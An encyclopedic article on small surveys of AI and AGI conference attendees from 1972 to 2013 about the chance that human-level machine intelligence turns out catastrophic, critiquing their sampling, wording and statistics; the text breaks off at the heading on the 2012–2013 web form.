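# Surveys of AI and AGI conference attendees on catastrophic outcomes, 2009 to 2013

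## The conferences, the surveyors and the terms

Between 2009 and 2013, researchers ran a few small surveys on how a machine with roughly human abilities would affect humanity. They mostly asked attendees of conferences on artificial intelligence (AI), many of whom belonged to a small community that pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad, human-like competence instead of skill at one task. The three main surveys collected 21, 35 and 170 responses. In the largest, which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out in 2012 and 2013, respondents gave a mean probability of 18% that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", a figure that writers have often repeated since. How informative that figure is depends on who responded and what they were asked.

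### The AGI conferences and the Oxford institute

Most AI researchers of the period worked on specific scientific and engineering problems. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes general AI as a distant guiding idea for this majority, while a small minority wanted to pursue it directly. The minority adopted the name AGI and had its own conference series. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel ran the earliest of the three surveys, AGI-09, which *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) places at the second of these conferences.

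The AGI conference attendees had obvious biases. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, points out in its running list *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) that people join projects they think are promising, and tend to be too optimistic about how soon their own projects will succeed. The same people also have the expertise closest to the question. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for consequences than for dates, because a person might attend an AGI conference out of enthusiasm or out of worry, and AI Impacts expects both sorts to attend.

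The other centre of activity was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, where Bostrom worked with Anders Sandberg. It held a meeting called Winter Intelligence on 14–17 January 2011. According to the institute's programme, Friday was for a symposium on the unity of consciousness, Saturday was for group, emotional and other unusual kinds of intelligence, and only Sunday was for the future of machine intelligence. Sunday's speakers included Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London, who spoke about building AGI from neuroscience and machine learning. Bostrom spoke about "the control problem", and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute spoke about why "friendly AI" is not simple.

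*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll taken that same Sunday. On the Monday, workshop participants discussed about 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to build better machines could quickly surpass human ability. Bostrom was therefore writing a book about the dangers while helping to run the poll, and some of the audience may have had his talk fresh in mind when they filled in the form. Such an audience was not a representative sample of AI researchers.

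### Why pollsters mostly asked about dates

AI Impacts lists twenty surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, four of them from before 2009. Questions about consequences were much rarer. No one seems to have studied why, but there are a few plausible reasons. A date is easy to ask for and can eventually be checked. AI researchers also had a long record of bold predictions that failed, which made dates the natural thing to argue about. A question about consequences requires respondents to suppose that human-level AI exists, and Müller and Bostrom note that some people ignored the whole subject or took it for science fiction.

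In 2006, three years before AGI-09, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name. Every living participant of the original workshop attended, as did some graduate students and a few theoreticians. Over three days, the organisers asked attendees 39 multiple-choice questions, which they answered on wireless handsets. The results were unpublished until Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed those for three questions, all about timing. Of the 123 people who voted on the earliest date by which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". It is not clear from the published accounts whether any of the other 36 questions were about consequences.

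Bruce Klein, then of the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, ran an informal online poll in August 2007 on when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. AI Impacts reports 888 respondents and a median answer between 2030 and 2050. The poll reached far more people than any of the conference surveys, but Sandberg and Bostrom describe its respondents as mostly AI optimists, so the larger sample does not make the results more reliable. The published accounts of this poll also concern timing.

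### Michie's takeover question

Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, had asked about consequences more than three decades earlier. His *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

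Michie wrote almost nothing about his method, and for a long time it was unclear even who had run the poll. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves that question open. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London. This looks like a misreading, because the article grew out of lectures there but Michie does not say that the 67 respondents were his audience.

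Powell (2023) gives a better account, based on the archives, in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Michie first used the questionnaire in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where ten men, nearly all from machine intelligence research and related industry, met to discuss the social implications of their work. He gave each participant two copies, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably to see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. He later gave the same survey to the 67.

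Besides the takeover item and several questions about dates, the form included a question on whether machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, leave it unaffected or cause it to atrophy. Most of the 67 respondents expected enhancement. Michie did not publish a cross-tabulation, so it is unclear how many of them also worried about takeover.

It is also unknown how many people "about half" refers to, because Michie counted only those who replied to the takeover question and did not give their number. For his question about when human-level machines would arrive, Müller and Bostrom read five values off his graph (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25) and label them percentages, but they add up to 62. They make more sense as numbers of people, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* puts the number of respondents at 63. If so, a few of the 67 skipped even that question.

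The wording is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. "Substantial" might mean 5% to one computer scientist and 40% to another, and "ultimate" gives no date. "Takeover" is not the same as disaster, since a respondent could imagine machines running human affairs tolerably well. Michie's result therefore can't be turned into a probability of catastrophe, and he offered it only as a sample of subjective opinion. Still, it shows that in 1972, long before AGI conferences began attracting people with hopes or worries about the technology, roughly half of the computer scientists who answered were unwilling to call the risk negligible.

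At Villa Serbelloni, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued that it was too early to speculate, and the group signed a statement concluding that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell adds that Michie tried to arrange a second conference for 1974, then 1975, then 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants.

FHI asked about outcomes again in July 2008, at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median for human extinction through superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for extinction through weapons built with molecular nanotechnology. Because these respondents were attending a meeting about catastrophes, Michie's poll remains the only known one before 2009 that asked computer scientists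 specifically about outcomes.

### What the words mean

An *outcome question* on a survey form asks how good or bad the consequences for humanity would be. The worst answer on the FHI forms of 2011 and 2012–2013 was "existential catastrophe". The term covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as people surviving forever under a tyranny they cannot overthrow. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sets this broader category aside and covers only extinction and the end of civilization. Neither FHI form defined the term, so a probability given for that answer is not a probability of extinction, although some respondents may have meant it that way.

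Both forms defined the machine intelligence they asked about, but the two terms are easy to confuse because they share the abbreviation HLMI. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom asked about *human-level machine intelligence*, which "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. Müller and Bostrom asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, which "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined this phrase to avoid terms that respondents might link to a particular camp.

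The 2011 definition seems harder to meet. A machine that could do the work of clerks, drivers and accountants, but could not produce an original scientific idea, might meet the 2012–2013 definition but not the 2011 one. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Both reports abbreviate their term to HLMI, but from here on HLMI means only the 2012–2013 term, high-level machine intelligence.

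The *sampling frame* is the list of people the surveyor could have asked, such as everyone registered for a conference. The *response rate* is the number who answered divided by the number asked. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms at Winter Intelligence and estimated a response rate of about 41%, which implies around 85 people in the frame. A low response rate biases the result only if the people who did not answer think differently from those who did. Careful handling of the returned forms cannot remove this *non-response bias*. *Self-selection* can distort a sample even earlier, when people decide whether to attend the conference.

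Finally there is the difference between a mean and a median, on which much of the later confusion turns. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median is the middle answer once they are in order. Suppose that five people give these probabilities, in percent, for an extremely bad outcome:

0, 0, 5, 10, 75

The five answers sum to 90, so their mean is 18, and their median is 5. Only one of the five people thinks the outcome is likely, and nobody gave an answer near 18.

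The mean of 18% is the average of the probabilities respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expect catastrophe. In this example that share is one in five, or 20%, which is close to the mean only by coincidence. The mean can be the same whether one person is very worried or everyone is slightly worried. If all five people had answered 18%, the mean would still be 18%, but none of them would expect catastrophe.

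Surveyors have a practical reason to use means. When respondents must divide 100% among several outcomes, the means also add up to 100%, but the medians usually do not. Müller and Bostrom's paper reports only means for the outcome question.

The table shows the relevant surveys of opinion on machine intelligence, starting with Michie's poll. It includes a 2011 poll at another AGI conference, AGI-11, for which AI Impacts lists 60 respondents.

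| Date | Survey and venue | Respondents | Response rate | Outcome question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's poll of British and American computer scientists | 67 | unknown | Risk of "takeover" in three verbal grades; effect on human culture |
| 2006 | AI@50, Dartmouth College | 89 to 123, depending on the question | unknown | None among the three published questions |
| August 2007 | Klein's poll, online | 888 | unknown | None in the published accounts |
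| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | unknown | Estimates of the risk to humanity |
| January 2011 | Winter Intelligence conference, Oxford | 35 | about 41% | Probabilities for five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad |
| 2011 | AGI-11 conference | 60 | unknown | Not described in AI Impacts' list |
| November 2012 to May 2013 | Müller and Bostrom's online form, sent to four groups | 170 responses | 31% | Probabilities for five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, adding up to 100% |

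## The AGI-09 elicitation of 21 researchers

The second AGI conference took place in Arlington, Virginia, on 6–9 March 2009. *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) reports that 100 people attended, most of them from academic institutions. Ben Goertzel, a leading advocate of AGI, helped organise the conference. He, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel gave 21 attendees a long questionnaire about how and when human-level AI might arrive. They published the highlights in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), and the full results in a journal article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011).

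Most of the questionnaire was about dates and technical approaches, and the abstract of the 2011 article does not mention consequences for humanity. But a few items were about whether the danger depends on who builds the machine, which Michie had not asked in 1972.

### Expert elicitation

The survey team called its method expert elicitation, which differs from an opinion poll in asking a few specialists for a lot of detail. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions.

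Participants at AGI-09 estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, doing as well as a third-grade schoolchild, producing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans altogether. For each, they gave a best estimate and the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The 55 years between the first and last dates show how unsure participants were, which a single date would not.

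Small groups are normal in expert elicitation. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face, using three scenarios for how strongly human activity would alter the planet's energy balance. All 14 ranked the behaviour of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. Identifying this gap in the experts' knowledge was useful, and it didn't require a large or representative sample of climate scientists.

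Baum and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from several earlier elicitations, in particular one that Morgan, Adams and Keith published in 2006 on aerosol forcing, the effect of fine airborne particles on the Earth's energy balance. The comparison with climate science is only partly reassuring, because the experts in the 2006 study could draw on measurements and physical models, while in 2009 there was no human-level machine to measure.

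Knol and colleagues, whom *We're only in it for the knowledge?* quotes in a discussion of environmental health, recommend expert elicitation where knowledge is insufficient and policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. AGI fits that description well. Morgan's definition is harder to satisfy because it requires experts to judge something in their own domain. Someone who writes reasoning software knows a good deal about it, but whether it would harm humanity also depends on politics, economics and military affairs, about which that person may know no more than anyone else. Morgan also warns against using elicitation as an easy substitute for doing the science, and in 2009 there was very little science on this question.

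One set of questions in the AGI-09 questionnaire asked how funding of $100 billion a year would change the dates, but because of a typing error some participants read $1 billion. When some participants asked what sort of Turing test was meant, the surveyors told them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test through tricks. Participants who didn't ask may have imagined a much easier test, which could have affected their answers to the outcome question because it relied on the same milestone.

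### The people who answered

Eleven of the 21 participants worked or studied at universities: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar, all in AI or related fields. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at major corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit organisation and one was a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

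The response rate is unknown because nobody has reported how many people Goertzel and colleagues approached. It would be 84% if they asked 25 people and 21% if they asked all 100 people at the conference. It is also unclear how they chose whom to ask. They say only that they surveyed "a number of leading specialists", all of whom had already thought seriously about AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues kept better records in a later survey. They approached attendees at random at three AI conferences in 2018, one of which included that year's AGI conference, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses.

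The survey team knew which AGI-09 participant had given which answers. After the first round, it emailed each participant individual follow-up questions, and 18 of the 21 answered. The published figures identify participants only by number, but each person keeps the same number throughout, so readers can compare a participant's predicted dates with that person's fears.

Because the researchers knew who gave each answer, they could ask participants for their reasons. This may also have made some participants more guarded. AGI was a small field in 2009, and Ben Goertzel was one of its central figures. A PhD student who hoped to work in the field might have been reluctant to tell him that his work would probably end badly. There is no evidence that anyone held back, but it can't be ruled out.

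Goertzel also had a stake in the outcome question, which asked respondents to compare an open-source project with two other developers. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe OpenCog, the open-source AGI project they were working on, and say they intuitively believe that open development is probably preferable to closed. Respondents who knew Goertzel's work could easily have guessed that he favoured the open-source project.

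The sample was probably also tilted towards people who shared Ben Goertzel's general outlook. A strong majority thought that combining many techniques was more likely to lead to human-level AI than any single technique, and his OpenCog design took that approach. This isn't conclusive, because combining techniques is also the safe answer for someone who doesn't know which one will work.

However, the participants were not simply promoting their field. Most doubted that a huge increase in funding would help much, and some thought it would slow progress because many scholars would focus on money and administration instead of research. Goertzel and colleagues reasonably take this as sincere, since the participants stood to gain from the funding. The answers on risk are also hard to explain as promotion, because they were not comforting, even though the conference was a leading advocate's own.

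### One question, three developers

Participants estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity once an AGI first passes the Turing test. They gave separate estimates for an AGI created by an open-source project, by the United States military, and by a private company focused on profit.

Accounts of the exact wording differ. AI Impacts, in its list of the questionnaire's contents, says this item asked for the probability of a "strongly negative-to-humanity outcome". The caption of the figure plotting the answers and the magazine article both have only "negative-to-humanity". The most likely explanation is that the questionnaire had the stronger phrase and the researchers shortened it when they wrote up the results, but this is a guess.

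The missing "strongly" matters because mass unemployment might well count as a negative outcome for humanity, but fewer people would call it strongly negative, and hardly anyone would call it extinction. One participant predicted that within thirty years computers would do nearly all trained intellectual work for pennies an hour, and that AGI would probably eliminate most decently paid jobs. Another imagined great wealth, better health and "a long and pleasant retirement for everyone". Both described a world where people no longer need to work, and they differed mostly on who gets the money.

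The reference to the Turing test also makes the answers harder to compare. Participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. Some expected a machine to do Nobel-quality science before it could pass the Turing test, because passing would require it to hide its superior abilities and imitate human quirks. They would expect a machine that passed to be extraordinarily capable already, while someone who regarded the test as ordinary social conversation could picture a much weaker machine. Two such participants might therefore give very different probabilities even if they agreed about how dangerous any particular machine would be.

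Published descriptions of the item also give no time limit, so a participant could have been thinking about the first few years after the machine's arrival or about all its eventual consequences.

### Disagreement about the danger

Goertzel and colleagues write that the answers "diverged wildly". Four participants gave more than a 60% chance of a negative outcome whichever developer built AGI first. Only four gave the same estimate for all three developers. The magazine article does not state whether these two groups overlap, and it gives no average estimate or ranking of the developers. AI Impacts reports only that the experts lacked consensus.

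The comments help explain why. Several participants worried mainly about the AGI itself, while others worried mainly that the humans who controlled it would misuse it. Someone in the second group would naturally care whether the controller was an army or volunteers. Someone in the first group might not, if they thought a machine cleverer than humans would escape anyone's control. But they might still care because some developers could be more careful than others in designing and testing it.

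Goertzel and Pitt discuss the arguments about openness in more detail than the survey could. Publishing the code lets many people look for mistakes and avoids having to trust a self-appointed elite, but it also lets a terrorist group copy the work and build something dangerous. Secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, because outsiders can seize a closed project by force, its leaders can be corrupted, and a member can defect with what they know. Goertzel and Pitt admit that they have no rigorous way to weigh these considerations. They also mention the argument that a moderately advanced AGI in the hands of an immoral person could be more dangerous than a highly advanced one going wrong by itself. On that view, the riskiest period might come before machines surpass humans, which is close to the situation people have to imagine when they answer a question about the Turing test.

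Asking separately about three possible developers was a good idea because it showed whether a person's estimate changed with the developer, as most apparently did. A single question about whether AGI would turn out badly would have mixed fear of machines with fear of armies and companies. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2011 poll also had a question about the type of organisation, but it was about which type would succeed first.

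### From three estimates to one

The AGI-09 answers are conditional probabilities, so they don't directly give even one participant's overall estimate of the risk. To get that, one also needs to know how likely the participant thought each developer was to come first. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of a negative outcome for the three developers, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the chances that each of them comes first, then

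overall probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Suppose a participant puts the probability of a negative outcome at 20% if the open-source project builds the first AGI, 60% if the military does and 40% if the company does. If she thinks their chances of building it first are 60%, 10% and 30%, her overall probability of a negative outcome is 30%. If she swaps the chances for the open-source project and the military, it rises to 50%, although her three answers stay the same. This calculation also assumes that one of the three builds the first AGI, but a university or another country's government could do so.

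The answers of the four most worried participants are easier to interpret. Each gave three probabilities above 60%, and any weighted average of those is also above 60%, so each must have thought a negative outcome more likely than not, at least if one of the three developers built the machine.

Their answers also set a minimum for the group's average. Four answers of 60% spread over 21 people come to 11.4%, so the mean for each developer would be more than 11% even if the other 17 had all answered 0%. The true mean was presumably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published counts. It would not be comparable with Müller and Bostrom's 18%, because a "negative" or even a "strongly negative" outcome covers more than an "extremely bad" one.

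Four out of 21 is 19%. This is a share of people and that 18% is a mean probability, so their closeness means nothing. The 19% is also a very imprecise estimate of the share of AGI researchers who were this worried. If the 21 had been a random sample from a large population of such researchers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 40%. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample was not random.

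Participants were not asked for a probability of extinction, so their answers can't be read as one. A participant who gave 70% might have been thinking of a military dictatorship, a collapse in wages or the death of everyone. At most, the answers show that in 2009 some of the people trying to build AGI thought it would probably turn out badly for humanity, and that most of those who answered thought it mattered who built it.

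Anders Sandberg compared these results with his own Oxford poll two years later. Blogging as Anders3 (2011), he wrote that people who answer such surveys seem to have a fairly similar mental model. This plausibly describes the AGI-09 participants' views on timing, since most expected human-level AI within decades, but they agreed much less on whether it would go well.

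## The informal polls at two 2011 conferences

Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed attendees at Winter Intelligence on Sunday 16 January 2011 using an anonymous paper form with eight questions, whereas the surveyors at AGI-09 knew who had given each answer. Anonymity let people answer freely, but nobody could ask them for their reasons afterwards.

### Who filled in the Oxford form

Thirty-five of roughly 85 people returned the form. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in other computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The other 13 came from business and from disciplines as different as neuroscience and literature. Fewer than a quarter worked directly on AI or robotics, so this was much less a poll of specialists than the AGI-09 survey was.

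Most respondents had thought about the subject before. They rated their prior interest from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("major research focus"), and the mean was 3.75. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* describes them as divided roughly evenly between the top three levels. An exactly even division would give a mean of 4, so a few people, perhaps four, must have chosen a lower level.

Sandberg and Bostrom don't say what time the poll was taken, so it is unclear whether respondents had already heard the day's talks on AI risk. According to the Future of Humanity Institute programme, Bostrom's talk began at 14:30 and Yudkowsky's at 17:45.

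### The five boxes

The outcome question came third, after questions about dates and which type of organisation would succeed first. Respondents considered how positive or negative the "ultimate consequences" of human-level "(and beyond human-level)" machine intelligence were likely to be, and wrote a probability in each of five boxes: "extremely good", good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Müller and Bostrom used these five categories again in 2012–2013.

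Sandberg and Bostrom shorten the last label to "extremely bad" when they discuss the results, but respondents saw the full label. The slash could mean either that "existential catastrophe" is another name for "extremely bad" or that it is one example. Someone who feared a terrible war from which humanity would recover could reasonably have chosen either of the last two boxes.

The words "ultimate" and "beyond human-level" also broaden the question beyond the first machine to match a human, to include superintelligence and the very long run. A respondent could expect the first decades to go well and still put a high probability in the last box.

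The form also had no instruction to make the five numbers add up to 100% or to assume that human-level machine intelligence would ever exist, although the question about organisations included that assumption. Two of the 35 respondents gave dates that implied such intelligence was impossible. They might have put everything under "more or less neutral", skipped the question, or imagined a world in which they were wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people answered this question, but only 32 answered a later one about how closely the first such machine would resemble a human brain.

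### High probabilities at both extremes

Sandberg and Bostrom found that the answers were bimodal, with more weight on "extremely good" and "extremely bad" than on the options in between. They published this result as a chart without numerical values, so there is no mean probability to compare with the 18% mean from 2012–2013.

Averages with two peaks can come from very different groups of people. Suppose half the respondents give 90% to "extremely good" and 10% to "on balance good", while the other half give 90% to "extremely bad" and 10% to "on balance bad". The group's averages, from best to worst, are

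45, 5, 0, 5, 45

If every respondent instead wrote down exactly those five numbers, the averages would be the same, but there would be no disagreement. In the first group, each person is confident and half of them must be wrong, while in the second, everyone expects an extreme result but nobody knows in which direction.

Sandberg and Bostrom, who had the individual forms, report that the pattern arose because many respondents gave strong weight to both extremes, not because respondents split into two opposed camps. Someone who gave catastrophe a high probability was therefore not necessarily a pessimist about the technology. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many respondents did this or how much weight they counted as strong. They also write of "great disagreement" about the consequences, so respondents presumably differed a good deal in how they divided their probability between the extremes.

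A simple argument supports both views. If humans' power over the world comes from their intelligence, a machine with much more of it could do enormous good or enormous harm, and a result in the middle would be surprising. In *What if we succeed*, his slides for a 2013 conference, Sandberg argues that intelligence is very powerful, that most motivations a machine might have would be unfriendly to humans, and that making such a machine safe is a hard problem that few people study. He concludes that the technology is "very, very risky, potentially terminal", and then turns to its benefits. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took a similar view in Oxford. According to the conference report, which a commenter quotes under *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, they discussed the foresight needed to reach "safe and beneficial" AI. The speakers may have led some respondents to expect extreme outcomes.

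One participant offered another interpretation, that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist, as great benefits that require extraordinary control. In that case the boxes are not mutually exclusive, and a person who gave 50% to each extreme might expect a mixture of the two rather than be unsure which will happen. The layout of the form is a less likely explanation, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the boxes provided, which would flatten the two peaks.

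### Three correlations out of 136

Sandberg and Bostrom also used correlations to check whether people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give a high answer to another. A correlation of 1 means that the two answers rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

Sandberg and Bostrom had 17 variables, which matches the number of items on the form if one counts three dates, six types of organisation, five outcomes, the machine's resemblance to the brain, the respondent's prior interest, and the chance that IBM's Watson computer would win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. Seventeen variables form 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs. They give 120, the number for 16 variables, but the error makes little difference.

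With so many pairs, some will look related by luck. At the usual 5% significance level, about seven of the 136 would pass even if no two answers had anything to do with each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so that each pair has to pass at about 0.04%. With 35 complete answers, this means that a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.57 in either direction. Three were:

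| First answer | Second answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Later date for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence | Higher probability of a neutral outcome | 0.8 |
| Higher probability that an "other" type of developer comes first | Higher probability of a neutral outcome | 0.66 |
| Higher probability that an open source project comes first | Higher probability of an extremely good outcome | 0.64 |

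An obvious explanation for the correlation of 0.8 is that some people think machine intelligence is overrated and expect it to come late and change little. Others might reason that a slow arrival would give society time to adapt. Either way, the correlation is between dates and the size of the impact, not whether the impact is good or bad. Sandberg and Bostrom report no significant correlation between early dates and the extremely bad outcome.

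If the connection is real, it affects every survey of this community. When AI Impacts compared predictions made since 2000, people working on AGI tended to expect human-level AI decades earlier than people in other areas of AI. An AGI conference would then have too few attendees who expect a neutral outcome, and attendees would put too much probability on the other outcomes, including both extremes.

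But a couple of people could have produced most of that 0.8 correlation. Half of the 10% dates fell between 2020 and 2030, and the latest, apart from "never", was 2080. Suppose 33 people's dates and neutral probabilities are unrelated, with standard deviations of 7 years and 10 percentage points. Adding two sceptics whose dates are 50 years later than the others' average, and whose neutral probabilities are 80 points higher, raises the correlation to about 0.76. Sandberg and Bostrom published no plot of the individual answers, so we can't tell whether something like this happened. They also don't explain how they treated "never" in the calculation.

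The open source result does not show that respondents thought an open source project would make a good outcome more likely, because the question was who would succeed first, not whose success would be best. The AGI-09 survey included a question closer to the second. Respondents who liked open source may have been hopeful about both its chances and the future. Even if the 35 respondents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.64 would run from about 0.39 to 0.80. The true value is probably towards the lower end, because this was one of the strongest of 136 correlations, and the strongest tend to be inflated by chance.

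The correlation between "other" developers and neutral consequences is the hardest to take seriously. Participants' suggestions for "other" included the finance industry, an accidental by-product of a narrow AI project, and "environmental bacterial" (sic). These have little in common, and there is no clear reason why they should lead to neutral consequences.

The table lists no correlation between the probabilities respondents gave to "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes, which supports Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that there was no clean split. If respondents had formed two opposed camps, those who gave a high probability to one outcome would have given a low probability to the other, and the correlation would have been close to −1, easily passing the Bonferroni threshold. A milder division, with a correlation of −0.4 for instance, would not have appeared in the table.

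### How little 35 forms can establish

Philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists, and everyone else gave statistically indistinguishable answers about outcomes. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that views "did not link strongly to their formal background". If this were so, the mix of professions at the conference would hardly have affected the result.

The groups were too small to reliably show a difference between philosophers and AI researchers. If individual probabilities for the extremely bad outcome had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the averages of six philosophers and eight AI researchers would have to differ by about 24 points to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. A poll of this size would usually miss a real difference of 10 points, with philosophers giving the higher probability. On the Watson question, the median philosopher gave the computer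 a 50% chance of winning and the median member of the general academic group gave it 70%, but even this gap was not significant.

Sandberg and Bostrom add that the 35 forms did not represent 35 independent opinions. Visiting groups attended the conference, and their members presumably had similar views. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, the number of unrelated people who would provide the same amount of information:

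effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of respondents, m is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group. If all 35 respondents had come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the effective sample size would be 35 / 3, or about 12. This is an extreme case, because many people surely came alone. Sandberg and Bostrom don't give the number or size of the groups.

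They acknowledged these limits, calling the exercise "merely an informal polling of an already self-selected group" and advising readers to take it with a large grain of salt. In his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), Sandberg wrote that it "doesn't prove anything in particular". These criticisms weaken the two-extremes finding less than they weaken the correlations, because the finding describes how particular people filled in their forms. It shows that combining great hope with great fear was common among the respondents, but not how common it was among AI researchers.

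### A true-or-false question at AGI-11

The AGI community held its own conference, AGI-11, later that year, on 3–7 August in Mountain View, California. Two of the people involved, Randal Koene and Moshe Looks, had also spoken at the Oxford meeting. *AGI-11 Conference Mountain View 3-7 August 2011* lists Koene among those who helped organise the conference, and the AGI Conference schedule lists Looks for its opening remarks. Some people may have answered both polls, which would make the results less independent than they look.

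James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who later published a book warning about AI, ran the AGI-11 poll with Ben Goertzel. After the conference they emailed participants two questions. Mills (2018) reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people responded out of more than 200 registrations, so the response rate was below 30% if everyone who registered received the email.

The first question was when AGI would arrive. For the second, people marked as true or false the statement that AGI, "however I define it", would be "a net positive event for humankind". About 85%, or about 51 of the 60, chose "true".

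Nobody skipped either question, which was one clear benefit of the poll's brevity. But many respondents who left comments complained about its structure and suggested more or different options. The statement had no option for "neutral", "it depends" or "I don't know". Someone who had just answered that AGI would never arrive still had to say whether its arrival would be a net positive. Respondents who thought AGI would make no difference had to choose "false", as did those who expected extinction. And because all respondents used their own definition of AGI, two people who chose "true" may have had different machines in mind.

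The 85% figure is compatible with the Oxford result, although by itself it seems much more optimistic. The table illustrates this with three invented respondents. It gives the probabilities, in percent, that each would write in the five Oxford boxes, and the answer each would probably give at AGI-11.

| Respondent | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | AGI-11 answer |
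|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 0 | True |
| Boris | 55 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 35 | True |
| Clara | 0 | 10 | 45 | 40 | 5 | False |

Anna and Boris give the same answer at AGI-11, although Anna sees no risk of catastrophe and Boris puts the probability at more than one in three. Clara, who mostly expects a disappointment, is the only one to choose "false", yet she thinks catastrophe is only one-seventh as likely as Boris does. If all 60 respondents had been like Boris, the poll would have shown that 100% of AGI-11 participants expected a net positive event, even though their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 35%.

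The answers are consistent with an average probability of anywhere from 7.5% to almost 57.5% that the outcome would not be net positive. This assumes that people chose "true" if they thought the chance of a net positive outcome was above 50%, and "false" otherwise. The average would be 7.5% if all 51 who chose "true" were certain of a net positive outcome and the other nine put its chance at 50%. It would be almost 57.5% if the 51 put the chance barely above 50% and the nine were certain that the outcome would not be net positive. Any share of that probability, from none to all, could have been for existential catastrophe.

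Even the assumption about 50% may be wrong, because "net positive" can also mean that the possible benefits outweigh the possible harms. A person who gave 90% to a wonderful future and 10% to extinction would choose "true" if they went by the most likely outcome. The same person might choose "false" if they thought extinction would be more than nine times as bad as the wonderful future would be good.

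Mills considers the results fairly similar to those of AGI-09. The answers on outcomes are roughly alike, since about 15% chose "false" at AGI-11 and four of the 21 people at AGI-09 gave a negative outcome more than a 60% chance regardless of who built the machine. The results are less similar to Oxford's, at least on timing. Nearly half of the AGI-11 respondents expected AGI before 2030, while nobody at Oxford gave a date earlier than 2030 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Different definitions may explain part of this gap, but the AGI-11 attendees were probably more confident of quick success than those at Oxford.

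## The 2012–2013 questionnaire sent to four groups

Fifteen months after AGI-11, Müller and Bostrom began a larger and more careful survey. They reused the five outcomes from the 2011 Oxford form, and this time they published the average probability for each outcome, overall and for each of the four groups they approached. The average for "extremely bad" was 18% overall and ranged from 6% to 24% across the groups.

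### The web form

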